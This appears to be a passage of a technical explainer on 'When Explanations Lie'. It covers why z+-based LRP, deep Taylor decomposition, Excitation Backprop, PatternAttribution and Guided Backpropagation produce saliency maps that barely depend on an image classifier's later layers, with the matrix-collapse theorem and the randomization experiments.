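# "When Explanations Lie": why many modified-backpropagation attributions ignore a network's later layers

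## Attribution maps and the test that some of them fail

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each feature of a neural network's input by how much it mattered to the network's output. For an image classifier the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the picture. If the network classifies a photograph as "cat", the bright pixels should be the ones that led to "cat". A large family of methods computes these scores by working backward from the network's output to the pixels, using hand-designed rules. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most of the methods they tested in this family produce nearly the same map whatever the network's last layers compute.

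People want such maps mainly to check a classifier's reasoning. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) points out that a yes or no is of limited use when an expert needs to know where in the image something is. Its maps for an aeroplane classifier gave positive scores to blue sky, which suggests that the classifier relied partly on the background. Other researchers have used one of these methods to locate the evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

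All of this assumes that the map depends on the whole network, including the later layers, which turn extracted features into a decision. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, the last layer uses the same features to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The "cat" and "dog" logits differ only because the last layer has different weights for the two classes. A method that ignores those weights produces the same map for both. The map may still show which parts of the image the network responded to, but it can't show why "cat" scored higher than "dog".

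### The gradient as a product of matrices

The simplest backward method is the gradient, which measures how much a logit would change if each pixel changed slightly. Its structure is easiest to see in a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and then replaces every negative result with zero:

$$h_l = [W_l h_{l-1}]^+$$

Here $h_0$ is the image, $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$, and $W_l$ holds that layer's weights. Convolutional layers fit the same form because a convolution is also a matrix multiplication.

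For any particular image, each unit either passes its value on or sits at zero. Write $M_l$ for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that passes its value on and a 0 for every unit that does not. (If the last layer has no cut-off at zero, $M_n$ is just the identity.) The chain rule then gives the gradient of the logit for class $k$ as one matrix factor per layer:

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = (W_1^T M_1)(W_2^T M_2)\cdots(W_n^T M_n)\,v_k$$

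The vector $v_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, so it picks out the class. The calculation runs from right to left, with the last layer's matrix acting on $v_k$ first and the first layer's matrix acting last. Information specific to the chosen class therefore enters at the right-hand end, and it reaches the pixels only if multiplication by all the earlier layers' matrices preserves it. The ordinary gradient does preserve it, but whether other backward rules do depends on what kind of matrices they multiply together.

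### Rules that replace the gradient

Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and some researchers also thought that they measured the wrong thing. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a scooter in which the empty street gets high gradient scores. The street is not evidence of a scooter, but it scores highly because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" logit. These researchers wanted to know how much each pixel actually present contributed to the score. This is easy to work out for a linear classifier, which adds up weight times pixel value over all the pixels, because each pixel's contribution is its own term in the sum.

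Modified backpropagation tries to extend these shares to deep networks. In place of a derivative it passes back a quantity called relevance, which starts at the chosen logit and ends at the pixels. Bach and colleagues built layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of such rules, around a conservation requirement: the relevance in each layer should add up to the same total, namely the logit itself. The pixel scores then divide up the prediction, with positive scores for evidence in favour of the class and negative scores for evidence against it. (Bias terms absorb some relevance, so in practice conservation is approximate.)

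Conservation does not settle which rule to use, as Bach and colleagues acknowledged. They gave an example of a rule that conserves relevance perfectly and yet gives every input the same sign as the prediction, as if no pixel ever counted against it. Two of the LRP rules matter most here. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $h_i$ the activation of neuron $i$, so that $h_i w_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributes to $j$. LRP-z shares out relevance in proportion to these contributions, whatever their sign:

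$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k h_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

The z+ rule does the same with the positive contributions only:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(h_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (h_k w_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

Suppose a neuron distributes a relevance of 2 among three inputs that contributed 3, 1 and −2. Under the z+ rule, the positive contributions total 4, so the inputs' shares of the relevance are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Under LRP-z, all three contributions total 2, so the shares are 3/2, 1/2 and −2/2.

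| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the neuron | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Relevance under the z+ rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Relevance under LRP-z | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Both rules conserve relevance, but only LRP-z keeps a record that input C pulled the other way.

In networks made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch), LRP-z gives each pixel a score equal to its value times its gradient. If each neuron's relevance is its activation times some multiplier, $R_j = h_j c_j$, then $h_j$ cancels the denominator in the LRP-z formula, because the two are equal for an active neuron. This leaves $R_i = h_i \sum_j w_{ij} c_j$, with the sum running over active neurons. The new multiplier, $\sum_j w_{ij} c_j$, is what ordinary backpropagation computes at this step. Repeating the step back to the input makes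 each pixel's multiplier its gradient, which is why Sixt and colleagues count LRP-z as a gradient method.

One reason to discard the negative contributions is that LRP-z can produce very large values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the three contributions were 3, 1 and −3.9, they would total only 0.1, and LRP-z would turn a relevance of 2 into 60, 20 and −78. Bach and colleagues noted that these values have no upper bound. One of their remedies was to normalize positive and negative contributions separately and weight the two parts by constants α and β. Later papers write the condition on these constants as α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the three inputs get 3, 1 and −2 instead. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative part disappears, which leaves the z+ rule.

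The z+ rule must also have looked well founded. Samek and colleagues showed that it matches the rule in Excitation Backprop, a method from a separate group, and that it follows from deep Taylor decomposition, which derives relevance from a Taylor expansion at each neuron. But the rule also gives every matrix in the backward product only non-negative entries, which makes the product collapse.

Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces crisp, appealing maps. But as Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observe, there is no ground truth for a correct map, so looking better does not make a map more accurate.

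### The 2018 randomization tests

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing attribution maps without ground truth by checking whether a map changes when the thing it should explain changes. Their parameter-randomization test replaces a trained network's learned weights with random ones and compares the new map with the original for the same image. The cascading version randomizes the last layer, then the last two, and so on down to the input, which took 17 steps on Inception v3, a large image classifier. The layer-by-layer version randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights in the others, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer.

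In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and trained networks on them to more than 95% accuracy on the training images. The networks could only reach that accuracy by memorizing the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces similar maps for such a network and for one that learned the true labels, its maps reveal little about the relationship between images and labels.

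Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. The team used Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, both with and without the signs of the scores. For photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), for which 1 means identical, and a comparison of the edge directions in the two maps. They also compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise and got an average SSIM of about 0.0003, so a high score does not arise by chance. The choice of measure still matters, and Hedström et al. (2024) later argued that the usual ones favour noisy maps.

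Gradient maps passed the parameter test. So did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed as the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, unsurprisingly, since it multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

The results were harder to interpret for gradient times input and for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Their maps still visibly kept the outline of the object after randomization, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the agreement disappeared. The outline comes from multiplying by the input. In MNIST, for example, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the network computes.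 These maps do respond to the weights, but someone looking only at the shape would miss it.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network and no training. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Their analysis of a network with a single convolutional layer suggests why. The gradient at a pixel in that network depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are active. Every pixel in a uniform patch of the image has the same pattern of active ReLUs and so the same gradient, while at an edge the pattern changes. Even a random filter will therefore tend to trace outlines, which explains how a heatmap can pick out a dog convincingly without using anything the network learned about dogs. The analysis covers only one layer, and they offered the extension to deeper networks only as a guess.

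Part of the 2018 evidence against Guided Backpropagation came from a programming error. Sixt and colleagues got different maps when they repeated the test, and they confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps from changing even after randomization reached the early layers. In their runs, the Guided Backpropagation map still did not change when they randomized the last layer. The original result was therefore overstated for the early layers, but it holds for the later ones.

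Passing this test proves little, since a method that drew fresh random noise each time would pass easily. Researchers dispute how much a failure proves. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of tasks confounded the 2018 experiments. Binder (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, reports that Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly on randomization tests but beat several gradient methods when researchers cover parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes.

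### From a reviewer's request to a general claim

The only version of LRP in the 2018 experiments was a close relative of LRP-z that approximates gradient times input, so the z+ rule was not tested. It was tested later, when an anonymous peer reviewer encouraged Sixt, Landgraf, Karl Schulz and another colleague to report the randomization checks in their paper proposing a new attribution method. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, as expected, but so did the version of LRP they tried. Its maps stayed similar even after they had randomized a large part of the network. Sixt and colleagues call the reviewer's suggestion "the starting point of this paper".

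"When Explanations Lie" (2020) claims that most modified-backpropagation methods share this failure. Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP with the z+ rule, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, and Guided Backpropagation (along with its relatives Deconv and RectGrad) all gave maps that barely depended on the later layers' weights. For the methods built on the z+ rule, Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the backward matrices, their product approaches a rank-one matrix as more of them are multiplied together. A rank-one matrix sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed direction. Guided Backpropagation and its relatives fail in a different way, because they set negative values to zero on the way back, which makes the backward pass non-linear.

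LRP-z does not collapse, because it amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT does not collapse either. It explains the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a reference image, and it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT to keep positive and negative relevance separate, it collapsed. PatternAttribution, which adjusts the weights by an estimate of where the signal lies in each layer's input, collapsed in their measurements, but they could not prove that it must.

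## Why the backward product collapses to one direction

Each step of the z+ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer before it. No entry is negative, and every column adds up to one. (Neurons with zero activation receive no relevance, so they drop out of the calculation.)

### A two-by-two example

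Take a network with two neurons in each layer, and suppose that every layer has the same matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.45\\0.30&0.55\end{pmatrix},\quad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0.650&0.525\\0.350&0.475\end{pmatrix}$$

The top entries of the two columns differ by 0.5, then by 0.25, then by 0.125, and both columns approach (0.6, 0.4). The gap halves each time because the columns overlap. The columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) share 0.3 in the top entry and 0.2 in the bottom entry, or 0.5 in total. This shared half contributes equally to both new columns, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other and leaves half of the old gap.

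Suppose relevance passes back through ten of these layers. If the later layers put it all on the first neuron, as (5, 0), it reaches the input as roughly (3.002, 1.998), and if they split it as (1, 4), it arrives as roughly (2.998, 2.002). The starting vectors were very different, but almost all that remains of either is its total, 5. A total of 10 would double both numbers, but normalizing the map for display would remove that difference too. The later layers can still flip the sign of the whole map by making the logit negative.

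### The theorem and its proof

In a real network the matrices differ from layer to layer, in shape as well as content. Theorem 1 of Sixt and colleagues deals with a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, where $A_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the input. Their sizes must stay below some bound, and none may have a column of zeros. The sequence must also have a limit. (If the shapes vary, the matrices of each shape must approach a limit of their own.) In that limit no column may be zero and no two columns may be orthogonal. For non-negative columns, orthogonal means that no row has a positive entry in both, as happens when two neurons draw on entirely separate inputs. Under these conditions, the theorem states, the product converges to a rank-one matrix:

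$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i=c\,\gamma^T$$

Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives the fixed vector $c$ scaled by $\gamma^T v$. Under the z+ rule, the columns sum to one, so the entries of $\gamma$ are all equal and $\gamma^T v$ depends only on the sum of $v$'s entries.

The columns of $A_1$ can be drawn as arrows from the origin. They have no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of those arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. The next matrix mixes the new arrows again, and the cone narrows towards a single ray. The layers nearest the input fix the original cone, while later layers only determine positions within it. This is why the final map can still vary from image to image and depend on the early layers.

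To turn the picture into a proof, Sixt and colleagues follow $s_n$, the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns of the product after $n$ matrices. New columns stay inside the old cone, so the widest angle cannot grow and $s_n$ never falls. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, $s_n$ converges to a limit. Suppose that limit is below 1. If some pair of columns stays closer together than the widest pair, repeatedly mixing that pair into the new columns raises $s_n$ by at least a fixed proportion each time. If all the pairs approach the same angle, $s_n$ still rises, because the sum of columns pointing in different directions is shorter than their combined length, and the length of the sum is in the denominator of the cosine. Either way $s_n$ would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible, so the limit must be 1. This argument fails only if the limiting matrix mixes its columns too little,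 which the theorem's conditions are meant to exclude.

Hajnal had already shown in 1976 that long products of square non-negative matrices approach rank one under broad conditions. *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (1979) describes when they do so at least exponentially fast. One important condition is that the product of some fixed number of the matrices always has only positive entries. Sixt and colleagues also point out that their theorem follows from a square-matrix result in Friedland's *Convergence of products of matrices in projective spaces* (2006), since one can group rectangular matrices into blocks whose products are square. Their own proof avoids algebraic geometry.

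The theorem gives no speed, though, and two small matrices show why that matters:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^n=\begin{pmatrix}1&n\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}^n=\begin{pmatrix}1&2^n-1\\0&2^n\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left is the simplest case of an example in *Almost sure convergence of products of 2 × 2 nonnegative matrices* (2013). The columns of its $n$th power line up as $n$ grows, but the angle between them shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$ and is still about 3.6 degrees at the sixteenth power. The matrix on the right meets every condition in the theorem's statement, but the columns of its powers end up 45 degrees apart.

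So the statement is too broad. The last line of the proof also excludes columns that lie along a single axis, which would rule out both examples, but the proof has another problem. It rescales every column to length one at each step, so it doesn't account for one column growing much faster than another. The z+ rule is safe because its columns all sum to one, so none can outgrow the rest. For such matrices, the overlap argument from the two-by-two example is enough by itself and also gives a rate. If every pair of columns in a layer's matrix overlaps by at least a tenth, that layer removes at least a tenth of the remaining gap.

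An infinite product is an idealization of a network with 16 or 50 layers. Sixt and colleagues accept that later layers may still have some influence over the direction when the product is finite, and how much they have must be measured.

### Negative entries make escape possible

The cone argument breaks down once a matrix has negative entries, because new columns can then leave the old cone. Changing the sign of one entry of $A$ is enough to prevent the collapse, but changing two brings it back:

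$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.3\\-0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by $B$ turns vectors as well as shrinking them. The angle between the columns of $B^n$ stays between about 85 and 118 degrees for every $n$. Two relevance vectors that start in different directions therefore still point in different directions after any number of layers.

The powers of $C$ collapse as those of $A$ do, because $C$ is $A$ with the sign of the second coordinate reversed throughout. The columns of $C^2$ are (0.70, −0.30) and (−0.45, 0.55), and those of later powers approach (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.6, 0.4), which lie on one line and point in opposite directions. Repeated multiplication by $C$ therefore brings every starting vector towards that line.

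Products of matrices with mixed signs often collapse too. Olivier and Thomas (2009), in *Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries*, recall standard results on products of random matrices, whose entries may have any sign. The columns of such a product line up if the matrices do not all preserve the same finite collection of smaller subspaces and some products of them come arbitrarily close to rank one after rescaling.

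Sixt and colleagues state without qualification that the gradient does not converge to a rank-one matrix, but they don't prove it. The gradient's matrices contain weights of both signs, as do those of LRP-z, but mixed signs are not enough to prove the claim. It is best read as an observation about the networks they tested.

### Convolutions collapse locally first

Sixt and colleagues state that the z+ matrices of dense layers, where every neuron connects to every input, satisfy the theorem's conditions. The matrix of a 1×1 convolution does not, because the convolution combines features only within each image location. Columns for different locations therefore have no positive rows in common, which makes them orthogonal, and the theorem excludes orthogonal columns. The collapse still happens separately at each location. The later layers still affect how much relevance a location gets, but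 no longer how it is divided among the features there. In the map, they can brighten or dim a region but cannot change the detail inside it.

With 3×3 convolutions, relevance spreads one step in every direction per layer, so relevance from nearby locations begins to mix. The global collapse is slower than in dense layers, and its speed depends on the size of the feature map. The last convolutions in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, work on a 7×7 grid, where relevance from opposite corners can reach the central location after three 3×3 convolutions. Sixt and colleagues found considerable global convergence in that part of the network.

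### Rules built to be non-negative

Deep Taylor decomposition falls under the theorem by design. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, expand each neuron's relevance around a nearby "root point", where that relevance is zero. The range of the neuron's inputs determines which root points are allowed, so each range leads to a different rule. Inputs that are never negative, as after a ReLU, give the z+ rule. Unrestricted inputs give the $w^2$ rule, which shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights, and pixels with a minimum and maximum value give a third rule. All three rules conserve relevance and keep it non-negative. Montavon and colleagues intended this and acknowledged that it assumes a model with no contradictory evidence.

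"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" calls an attribution map "consistent" if it is non-negative and adds up to the network's output. The paper also notes that spreading the output evenly over all the pixels would meet this definition. Such a map depends on the network only through its total. When a z+ chain has fully collapsed, the later layers likewise affect only the map's total.

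Excitation Backprop derives the same matrices from a probabilistic definition of relevance. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) defines a neuron's relevance as its chance of being picked in a random descent that starts at the network's output and chooses a "winner" in each layer given the winner in the layer above. As *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) explains, the descent uses only connections with non-negative weights, and the probabilities add up to the same total in every layer. The columns of a z+ matrix are then the transition probabilities of a random walk. If the steps mix well enough, the walk's final position is almost independent of its starting point, which here is the class being explained.

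The theorem doesn't cover LRP-αβ with β above zero, because some entries of its matrix are negative. The matrix is $\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-$, where $Z^+$ holds the shares of the positive contributions and $Z^-$ those of the negative ones. As with $B$ and $C$, the product may or may not collapse. In practice, Sixt and colleagues found that it still collapsed with the most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1.

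### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Both of these methods try to separate signal from noise in a layer's input by learning a direction for each neuron, its "pattern", as *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes. For a neuron with weight vector $w_i$, Sixt and colleagues write the pattern as

$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w_i}{w_i^T\,\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w_i}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which records how they vary together. PatternNet runs the backward pass with patterns in place of weights.

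The argument that PatternNet collapses rests on a resemblance to power iteration, which finds a matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. Each step turns the vector towards that eigenvector. A pattern is, up to scale, the result of applying one step to a weight vector, using the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. All the patterns in a layer therefore lean towards the direction in which that layer's inputs vary most.

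A single pattern matrix might pull vectors only weakly towards one direction, so Sixt and colleagues checked the matrices' singular values. These measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. In VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the first singular value was more than six times the second for almost all the pattern matrices. This is good evidence, though not proof, of a strong pull towards one direction. Sixt and colleagues add that this may even be desirable for PatternNet, since the method is supposed to recover the signal.

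PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern and uses the result to propagate relevance. The backward matrix is $(W\odot A)^T$, where $A$ now holds the layer's patterns. The known theorems about such entry-by-entry products were not strong enough to prove a collapse. The case is easy if a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because each pattern is then a rescaled copy of the weight vector. The products become squared weights divided by their sum, which is the $w^2$ rule from deep Taylor decomposition, so the columns are non-negative and each adds up to one. Real inputs are correlated, so some products can be negative.

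With real patterns, the ratio of the first singular value to the second was considerably larger for $W\odot A$ than for the plain weights. Large ratios in separate layers build up along the chain only if the direction that one layer stretches most lines up with the direction that the next one stretches most. Sixt and colleagues therefore computed a matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. The ratio shrank with plain weights but grew for some layers with PatternAttribution, which suggests that its layers are better aligned. They acknowledge that all of this evidence comes from a single set of patterns.

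### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, describes separate accounts for positive and negative relevance, which sounds like a recipe for collapse. What saves the method is the rule for linear layers. For inputs that lie above their values for the reference image, the positive account is

$$R_l^{+}=(W^+)^T R_{l+1}^{+}+(W^-)^T R_{l+1}^{-}$$

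where $W^+$ holds the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. Negative relevance passing through a negative weight thus becomes positive relevance, and the two accounts mix at every layer.

The altered DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues tested passes positive relevance only through $W^+$ and negative relevance only through $W^-$. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. So, in effect, is the negative chain, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. Both chains should therefore collapse, and the altered method did collapse in the experiment. This is strong evidence that mixing positive and negative relevance protects DeepLIFT in these networks, although no theorem guarantees that it always will.

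A simpler reason applies in one common setup. DeepLIFT gives the same result as gradient times input when it uses the "Rescale" rule, the reference is zero, and the activation functions map zero to zero, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes.

### Guided Backpropagation, Deconv and RectGrad

These three methods have no fixed chain of matrices to collapse. Deconv zeroes negative backward values at each ReLU, as Guided Backpropagation does, but it also lets values through units that were inactive on the forward pass. RectGrad zeroes the lowest part of the gradient, which was 98% of it in the tests by Sixt and colleagues. What gets zeroed depends on the relevance itself, so the backward pass is non-linear and Theorem 1 does not apply. (A later account, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), does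 treat Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad together with LRP.)

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already explained why Guided Backpropagation barely responds to the choice of class. They began with a small random network: one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a dense layer that computes the logits. Consider one patch $y$ of the image. Its part of the gradient map is a sum of the filters $w_i$ that responded to the patch, each multiplied by the weight $v_{ik}$ that connects its response to class $k$. Those weights are random and of both signs, so the sum is noise. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative ones:

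$$\sum_{i:\;w_i\cdot y>0}[v_{ik}]^+\,w_i\;\approx\;\text{a positive multiple of }y$$

The random filters that respond to an image patch $y$ all have a positive dot product with it, though they otherwise point in many directions. When enough of them are added with positive weights, their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel and the sum looks like the patch. Doing this for every patch reconstructs the image. Almost any set of positive weights gives the same result, so the class makes no difference.

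The argument holds only when there are many filters relative to the size of each one, as in convolutional layers, where filters are small. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed to bring the error below 0.1. The recovery fails in a dense layer, where each filter is as large as the whole image. Even 70,000 hidden neurons on a shrunken photograph gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters did. Deconv gives noise in the small network because it also includes the filters that did not respond. With max-pooling added, Deconv recovers the image too, because pooling sends values back mainly to units that were active.

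In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the filters are no longer random and patches they do not respond to, such as those without edges, disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues argue that the class still makes no difference because, in VGG-16, backpropagating from any neuron in the first dense layer gives almost the same map. This is the weakest step, because they base it on two randomly chosen neurons whose incoming weights have histograms that look alike. Two neurons can have the same histogram and still have their large weights in quite different places.

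Their experiments support the conclusion anyway. Across 10,000 photographs, switching between two random classes changed the gradient map far more than it changed the Guided Backpropagation or Deconv map. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, while the other two stayed almost the same. When they kept the trained convolutional layers but randomized the dense layers' weights, Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map as for the fully trained network.

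## What the measurements on trained networks found

Because the theorem gives no rate of convergence, Sixt and colleagues first ran a simulation with random matrices, one for each layer of VGG-16 and with that layer's shape. They multiplied the matrices in the order of the backward pass, from the last layer to the first. They treated every convolution as a 1×1 convolution, so a 3×3 kernel with 256 and 128 channels became a 256×128 matrix. After each multiplication, they took the median cosine similarity between the columns of the product. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

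Chains of non-negative matrices collapsed exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, their columns pointed in the same direction to within floating-point precision. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed the collapse only a little. In the two-by-two example, the gap between the columns only halved at each step. Wide layers collapse faster because each new column is a positively weighted sum of hundreds of old columns, and sums of that many vectors tend to be close to the average.

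Sixt and colleagues also drew matrix entries of both signs from a normal distribution, then multiplied the positive ones by α and the negative ones by β. The chains still collapsed when β was below 4, so the team included LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 in its tests on real networks, as a setting that might avoid the collapse.

Trained networks could behave differently. Their weights have structure, the image determines which neurons are active, and 3×3 convolutions spread relevance between locations.

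### Three ways to look for the collapse

Sixt and colleagues tested three trained networks, using 200 validation images. The smallest has four convolutional layers and two dense ones, and sorts small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were trained to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. VGG-16 ends in three dense layers, while ResNet-50 has only one and also has shortcut connections that carry a block's input around the block.

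The simplest test computes one map for the logit of the correct class and another for a logit picked at random, then compares the two with SSIM. The network and the image stay the same, so any difference between the maps must come from the choice of logit.

In the cascading randomization test from 2018, randomizing the last layer sometimes flips the sign of a whole z+ map, which would lower the SSIM score sharply. "When Explanations Lie" corrects for this by comparing each new map with the original both as it is and with its signs inverted, and keeping the higher score.

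They also introduced a new measure, cosine similarity convergence (CSC). It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and replace its relevance with a vector of random numbers.
2. Pass this vector back towards the input, using the method's own rule.
3. Do the same with another random vector.
4. At each layer on the way, compute the cosine similarity between the two.

Two random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost perpendicular, so their similarity starts near 0. If the backward product has collapsed to rank one, both vectors end up on the same line and their similarity is 1, ignoring sign. Sixt and colleagues used five random vectors per image, which gave them 1,000 of these paths for each network.

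CSC follows the vectors layer by layer, so it can show where the information disappeared, whereas SSIM compares only finished maps. CSC also rules out the possibility that maps are similar because two classes really depend on the same pixels. Its relevance vectors are random and unrelated to any class, so if they line up, the backward rule must be the cause. The ratio of the first singular value of the whole product to the second would be a more direct measure, but Sixt and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation for matrices of this size.

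Sixt and colleagues calculated CSC separately at each location in convolutional layers, so it can't detect whether later layers still brighten or dim whole regions. Only the tests on finished maps show whether this happens.

### What they found

In the random-logit test, the collapsing methods had SSIM scores very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Even methods that don't collapse can therefore produce fairly similar maps for two different classes, so a moderately high SSIM is not enough to diagnose a collapse.

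"When Explanations Lie" uses LRP-α1β0 to explain VGG-16's output for a picture of a cat and a dog. It compares a map for "Persian cat" with one for "King Charles spaniel", both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The L1 difference between the maps, which is based on the absolute differences between pixels, was 0.000371. Even if that is an average per pixel and not a total, it is less than 0.04% of the scale. Someone comparing the maps would conclude that the network used the same evidence for both classes.

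The randomization test split the methods into the same two groups. For one group, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers, while the other group's maps changed. The split was the same on ResNet-50.

CSC reached at least 0.99 for all the modified-backpropagation methods except LRP-z and DeepLIFT, so vectors that began almost perpendicular ended up within about 8 degrees of each other. LRP-α1β0, PatternNet and the altered DeepLIFT collapsed fastest. PatternAttribution collapsed more slowly, but still exponentially. This result matters because no proof covers PatternAttribution. LRP-α5β4 collapsed less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy, and it still collapsed considerably on ResNet-50.

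On the small network, the median CSC for LRP-α1β0 was above 1 − 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. This network has only six layers, so the collapse does not require a very deep network. One likely reason is that its first dense layer connects 8,192 inputs to 1,024 neurons, which mixes relevance from the whole image in a single step.

On ResNet-50, the altered DeepLIFT's cosine similarity oddly fell to 0 in the layers nearest the input, which looks as if the method avoided the collapse. Sixt and colleagues attribute the drop to numerical instability. This seems plausible, but it makes the ResNet-50 evidence about this method weaker than the VGG-16 evidence.

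### Repairs that leave the collapse in place

Other researchers had already noticed that some of these maps hardly depend on the class, and had proposed fixes. Sixt and colleagues examined three of these fixes and found that each made the maps depend more on the class but didn't remove the underlying problem.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues had recommended a composite method that uses LRP-z in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutions. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights does change the composite map, but it mostly changes the strength of whole regions and leaves the detail inside them the same. This is because the random vectors, as measured by CSC, stay apart through the dense layers and begin to align where LRP-αβ takes over. The map may still be good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the left or right half of a picture supports "cat".

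The composite is less effective on ResNet-50. The network averages each feature over all locations just before its single dense layer, so the backward pass gives every location in the last convolutional layer the same gradient vector. The convolutions on the 7×7 grid then mix relevance from different locations, and Sixt and colleagues found that the map as a whole still collapsed.

Contrastive LRP, from Gu and colleagues, makes one map for the chosen class and another for all other classes combined. It divides each map by its sum, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. Sixt and colleagues note that the result resembles the difference between their cat and dog maps. Contrastive Excitation Backprop subtracts earlier, in the final dense layer. It computes the usual shares from that layer's positive weights, computes another set with every weight's sign reversed,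 and passes on the difference. This puts negative entries into one matrix, but the layers below still use the z+ rule.

In the two-by-two example, dividing the starting vectors (5, 0) and (1, 4) by their sums gives (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), which differ by 0.8 in each entry. After ten layers, the difference is about 0.0008. If software rescales this difference to fill the colour range, the map can look sharply class-specific. The difference does contain information about the later layers, but every additional z+ layer shrinks it further. Sixt and colleagues likewise note that contrastive Excitation Backprop's maps would become class-insensitive again if the network had more dense layers.

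Sixt and colleagues also disagreed with Gu and colleagues about what causes the collapse. Gu and colleagues had argued that it happens because the backward pass leaves out the ReLU masks, which record which neurons were active, and the pooling switches, which record which inputs were selected at each pooling step. Sixt and colleagues attributed it to the matrices themselves.

### Why few people had noticed

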